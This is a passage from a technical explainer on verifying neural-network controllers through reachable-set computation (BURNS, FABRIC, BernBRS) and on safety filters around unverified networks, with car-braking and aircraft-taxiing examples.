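For nonlinear systems, Rober and colleagues represent a ReLU network exactly, using binary variables for its units, and bound the dynamics between piecewise linear functions. The resulting problems are harder to solve. *BURNS* (Sidrane and Tumova, 2024) uses similar problems to find states from which a network is certain to reach a goal. It starts from simulated successes and finds how far each can be enlarged before it might include a state that misses the goal. For a robot with two state variables and a network with three layers of ten units, seven steps took between 3 and 13 minutes, and the longest calculation covered about 94 percent of the true set. Solving time grew quickly with the horizon, and the seventh step took more than half of the total.

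One response is to use fewer backward steps. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, propagate the initial states forward for most of the horizon and the failure set backward for the rest. For a car model with four variables, they ran 47 of the 50 steps forward. If the forward sets avoid the failure set, and the last one also avoids the backward sets, the network is safe for the whole horizon. Their method handles nonlinear dynamics and bounded disturbances, but requires a ReLU network that receives the state. They tested it on problems with up to six variables. *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (2025) also describes verification of such systems as limited in high dimensions and over long horizons.

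Changing the network itself can make the bounds tighter. *BernBRS* (Albool and Shoukry, 2026) uses networks whose units apply polynomials written in a form that makes their range quick to bound. The method was tested on image classifiers with up to 2.3 million parameters. For each test image, it searched a small box of similar images for those whose output met a given condition, and about half of the box did.

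They ran their own version of Rober and colleagues' method on the same networks for about as long as the new method. In 105 of 108 runs it returned the whole box, which is sound but useless, and it never found an image that certainly satisfied the condition. The new method did find such images. Averaged over three test images, they made up 2 to 85 percent of the true set, depending on the network, with the lowest shares for large networks. The older method was not designed for these polynomial units, and a classifier has no motion to follow over time, so the result is better evidence about bounding large networks than about control.

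Albool and Shoukry also analysed a simulated running robot with 17 state variables over up to 20 time steps (one second). They used a linear approximation of its motion along a recorded run. Their guarantee covers only that approximation, which can be inaccurate when a foot touches the ground at a different moment than in the recorded run.

Chakraborty and Bansal's grid method worked with a large image network and a planner without any knowledge of their structure, and it would work with any nonlinear dynamics, but it is limited to about five or six variables and gives no proof. Set propagation gives a proof and can handle more variables, but only for models and networks that it can bound tightly. None of the proofs by Rober, Akinwande and their colleagues involves a camera, because such a proof would need a bound on every image the camera could produce in a region.

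### Filtering an unverified network

An engineer can also leave the network unverified and put a safety filter around it. The filter uses the tube computed for the best controller, which doesn't depend on the network, so retraining the network doesn't require recomputing the tube.

For the car at 15 metres and 10 m/s, the filter lets the software brake at half strength for about 1.2 seconds. By then the car is 5 metres from the wall and moving at 7.1 m/s, and the best controller's V has fallen from 5 to zero. The filter then brakes fully, and the car stops at the wall. In practice the filter would switch slightly earlier, since touching the wall counts as failure.

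With a filter, the proof of safety depends on the filter instead of the network. The value function must not label unsafe states safe, the disturbance must stay within its assumed limits, and the full braking force must be available. The filter also needs an accurate measurement of the state. If the car is moving at 10 m/s but its sensor reads 9, the filter doesn't brake until the wall is 8.1 metres away, although the car needs 10 metres to stop.

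The state is hard to determine reliably from camera images. If the taxiing aircraft's filter used the same position estimates as its controller, the marking that caused errors in those estimates would affect both. An independent sensor avoids this. The failure detector doesn't need a position estimate, but it relies on the same camera and on having been trained on similar images.

A weak fallback also has to take over earlier than full braking would. The best controller's tube shows the last moment at which the best control can still succeed, which is too late for an aircraft that needs 50 metres to stop. Chakraborty and colleagues' detector flags states from which the original controller will fail, so it can act while a weaker fallback still has room to work. To check whether that is early enough, the engineer can compute a tube for the network, detector and fallback together, because the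 three form another fixed policy. Chakraborty and colleagues did this to obtain the figure of 14.83 percent.
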